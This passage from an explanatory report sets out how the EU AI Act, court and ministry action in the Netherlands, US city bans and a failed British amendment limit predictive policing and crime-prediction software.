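*Profiling* means, as in EU data protection law, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour, finances or movements. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. It would be illegal for a police force to score residents on their debts, addresses and cars and then visit the 20 with the highest scores.

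The word *solely* limits the ban most, because a score no longer rests on profiling alone once the force adds some other kind of information. To prevent easy evasion, the guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. A noise complaint from five years ago should not be enough to exempt the system, but solid evidence of a recent burglary probably would be. Authorities and courts will have to decide anything in between case by case.

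The last clause makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. A detective with a witness statement against a suspect could consult a risk score. An officer who merely approves whatever the software produces could not rely on this exception, because the human assessment has to be meaningful. The guidelines are looser in one example, which allows software to pick out suspicious behaviour in a crowd, apparently before any such facts are established, if a person then properly assesses the result.

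| System | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Predicts which residents will offend from debts, addresses and cars | Banned |
| Helps a detective assess a suspect whom a witness has identified | Allowed as high-risk |
| Helps an official assess a convicted prisoner's risk, using the criminal record | Allowed as high-risk |
| Predicts who will become a victim of crime | Allowed as high-risk |
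| Maps where burglaries are likely, without profiling individuals | Outside the ban |
| Serves only national security | Outside the whole Act |

PredPol's maps and most recidivism tools would thus remain lawful in the EU. High-risk systems will have to meet further requirements, but not before December 2027.

Fair Trials, a human rights organisation, had campaigned for a complete ban since 2021. Its *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* criticises the final deal for being much weaker than the version the European Parliament passed in June 2023, and for omitting the place-based systems that police across Europe use. The organisation also feared that governments would exploit the national security exemption. The Act limits that risk somewhat, because a system that serves both national security and ordinary policing has to comply.

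A Dutch case suggests that older laws may do more than the ban. The country's probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discriminating. The justice ministry told the service to fix OxRec or stop using it, and did not need Article 5(1)(d) to do so.

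### City bans in the United States

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, PredPol's home city, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had already stopped using the software in 2017. The council may still approve a tool if peer-reviewed research supports it and it will not perpetuate bias. This effectively puts the burden of proof on a tool's supporters, as Wang and colleagues recommend. New Orleans banned predictive policing later in 2020, and Oakland did so in early 2021.

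More often, departments chose to stop using the tools. Los Angeles ended LASER, its programme for identifying likely offenders, in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) attributes such decisions to weak evidence of benefit, worries about bias and loss of public trust. Unless a ban is in place, a police chief can bring the tools back without a vote.

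Both approaches struggle to cover predictive software sold under another name. The R Street Institute notes that SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, took over the clients of PredPol's successor and now sells prediction as part of a wider package. Vendors increasingly use terms such as "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". A law that refers to a product by name or label will miss these systems, so a workable ban has to define the software by what it does.

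### Britain's proposed ban

Siân Berry, a Green MP, tried to write such a definition into British law in June 2025. Eight other MPs supported her amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, new clause 30, which would have stopped police forces in England and Wales from using automated decisions, profiling or AI to assess how likely people or groups are to offend. Its wording closely follows the European Parliament's rejected version. It omits the word "solely" and covers predictions based on a person's location or on the past crimes of groups, so it could have banned police from using many place-based tools. But it applied only to police, so prisons and probation could have kept using OASys.

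Berry told the Commons that, beyond problems of accuracy and bias, the tools infringe privacy and the presumption of innocence "at their heart". She also proposed a fallback, new clause 22, which would have regulated automated police decisions by giving people redress, more information and the right to ask for human involvement.

The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026, apparently without the ban. Jenny Jones's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the amendments that she and other Green peers pursued in the House of Lords, which deal with protest and facial recognition but not predictive policing. In September 2026, Open Rights Group was still petitioning the new prime minister to prohibit AI that supposedly predicts crime. Its petition, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, had 114 signatures.

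Government policy is moving the other way. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* reports that the Home Office announced £115 million in January 2026 for Police.AI to spread the technology across all 43 forces, though the money covers administrative software as well as prediction. Parliament may return to the subject, since the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November 2026 into how police use new technology and whether it delivers the benefits that forces expect (*New inquiry*, 2026).
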